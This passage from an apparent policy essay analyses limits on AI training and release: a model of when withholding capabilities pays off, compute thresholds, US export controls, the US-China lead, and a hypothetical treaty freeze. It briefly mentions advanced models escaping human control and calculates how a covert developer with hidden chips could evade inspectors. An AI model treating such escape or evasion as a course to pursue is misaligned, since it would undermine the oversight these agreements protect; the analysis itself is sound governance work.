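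This argument answers much of Kapoor and Narayanan's objection about feasibility, because a rule that lasts two years succeeds as long as people build the defences in that time. Toner adds that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast. She also limits the argument to misuse by people, because nobody has experience of adapting to machines more capable than humans.

A delay affects defenders too. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) presents a model of this choice for open-weight releases. A developer can withhold a capability or release it, and adversaries may obtain it independently at a rate λ. If ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, the harm from adversaries under withholding is proportional to

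λ / (λ + ρ)

This is close to 0 if adversaries would take a very long time to get the capability, and close to 1 if they would get it almost immediately. Release gives it to them at once, but also gives it to defenders. Withholding therefore becomes less attractive as λ rises. The break-even point is

λ = ρθ / (1 − θ)

Here θ is the advantage of withholding if adversaries could never get the capability on their own, divided by the total harm they would do if they had it from the start. If θ is 0.8 and ρ is 10% a year, the break-even rate is 0.4 a year, so withholding is better only if adversaries would take more than two and a half years on average to get the capability. If θ falls to 0.5 because the capability is more useful for defence, the average wait has to exceed ten years.

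The same reasoning applies to limits on training, but only for capabilities that help defenders. Someone who fears that a sufficiently advanced model would escape human control sees no defensive benefit in training it, so λ matters much less. Even a short delay is then worthwhile, unless the rule makes the eventual developer less careful.

Supporters of partial enforcement also point out that higher costs exclude most potential evaders. In the invented example, a tenfold increase in cost removes 90% of the actors that would otherwise want the capability. The ten that remain are those that value it most, likely governments and the largest companies. Excluding the others therefore matters a great deal for preventing criminal misuse but little for a race between states. The expected penalty adds to a company's cost of acquisition, but a hostile government may ignore it.

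Governments could also keep lowering the threshold. To keep up with threefold progress each year, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 10^24 after about four years and to 10^22 after about eight. At that point a run on 16 H100s could exceed the limit in just over a week, and inspectors would have to watch universities and small firms. Lower thresholds can extend a restriction, but they eventually lead to the surveillance that Kapoor and Narayanan warned about. Toner compares this to a world in which bomb makers needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion.

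*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) raises a more sweeping objection, that AI development is fundamentally unverifiable because weights can be copied and training can take place covertly. It adds that leading in AI brings prestige, whereas chemical and biological weapons bring disgrace, so restraint looks like weakness. Weights can indeed be copied, but today's largest training runs are hard to hide because they need conspicuous buildings and chips from very few factories. Covert training will become easier as the required compute falls.

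### One country acting alone

Within one country, it is only partly true that limits bind careful developers and leave the frontier to careless ones, as critics often argue. A domestic company that ignored a licence requirement would have offices, staff and customers within reach of the authorities, and licensing can stop a careless company while letting a careful one continue. The critics' argument is stronger for companies abroad, which may be out of reach.

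The US order restricting access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted less than three weeks. It tested a one-country restriction, though on access to models instead of training. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the reversal showed how hard such a restriction is to sustain while comparable capabilities are available elsewhere. The order did achieve something, since the government lifted it after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards.

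Since then American companies have mostly decided for themselves which foreign customers to serve. According to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*, the Financial Times found that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singaporean subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military, but the export rules on AI do not cover their subsidiaries, so OpenAI and Google could supply them legally.

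A unilateral limit on training would face a harder problem, because foreign developers could continue while domestic ones stopped. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has put the American lead over China at six to nine months and argued that every month counts. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates the lead at about six and a half months, based on dozens of tests, but disputes his conclusion. It says the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China and argues that China could not keep up without American help.

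The figures partly support this. If compute alone determined the lag, a 16-fold disadvantage would put China 14 months behind at tenfold progress a year and two and a half years behind at threefold. The real lag is shorter, perhaps because Chinese companies distil American models and rent or smuggle American chips. But a country's total computing power is a poor guide to how much goes into one model, and efficient methods developed in China may explain some of the difference.

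The effect of a unilateral limit therefore depends on which country imposes it. The United States could limit its own developers and slow foreign ones by controlling the chips and model outputs they use, although Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips already make up about a third of China's AI capacity. In a country that supplies neither chips nor leading models, a limit would mostly move training elsewhere. Even in the United States, a limit would use up a lead of months, and Barnett thinks that sustained restraint of almost any kind requires international verification.

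### An agreement between the United States and China

An agreement between the two countries would cover most of the leading developers. The careless developer would then be a secret project inside a member state, a state that had stayed out, or a group working with old or smuggled chips, rather than an open competitor with thousands of employees. Any of these would start far behind.

If the two governments froze training when the best models took 10^27 FLOP, a secret developer with nearly 12,000 H100s at a hidden site could perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The developer would need a tenfold improvement in efficiency to match the best models. That would take 2.1 years if efficiency improved threefold a year, one year if it improved tenfold and seven months if it improved sixtyfold. Unless inspectors found the site, the secret developer would then take the lead. Limits on research would lengthen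 these periods, because most new methods would no longer be published. An agreement would also have to slow open-weight releases, or the secret developer could start from a published model.

The freeze would be much less useful if models far below the frontier were already dangerous, because the same hidden site could reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty, in about a day. The agreement would then depend on finding nearly every hidden cluster, and the two governments' chip records would matter more than their lead.

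Barnett expects each country to bring its allies into such an agreement. He thinks this would be harder if more countries developed advanced AI or if more were aligned with neither side. A war between the two sides would rule out negotiation. He cites the START treaties as a precedent for cooperation between rivals, because under them the United States and the Soviet Union allowed invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. He thinks leaders are unlikely to accept similar inspections of AI today, but might if they came to see them as necessary to avoid a catastrophe. He expects that a government worried enough to restrain its own companies would also be willing to punish violations.

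Governments might reach smaller agreements first. Since 2019, Brookings, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. Its American and Chinese participants have written essays on whether their governments could coordinate against the misuse of AI by terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups. Neither government gains from such misuse, so they may find it easier to agree on preventing it than on capping their own training. The participants also consider whether two countries would be enough. Two probably would not be enough for a capability that keeps getting cheaper, because these groups could train or run their models wherever inspectors had no right to go.
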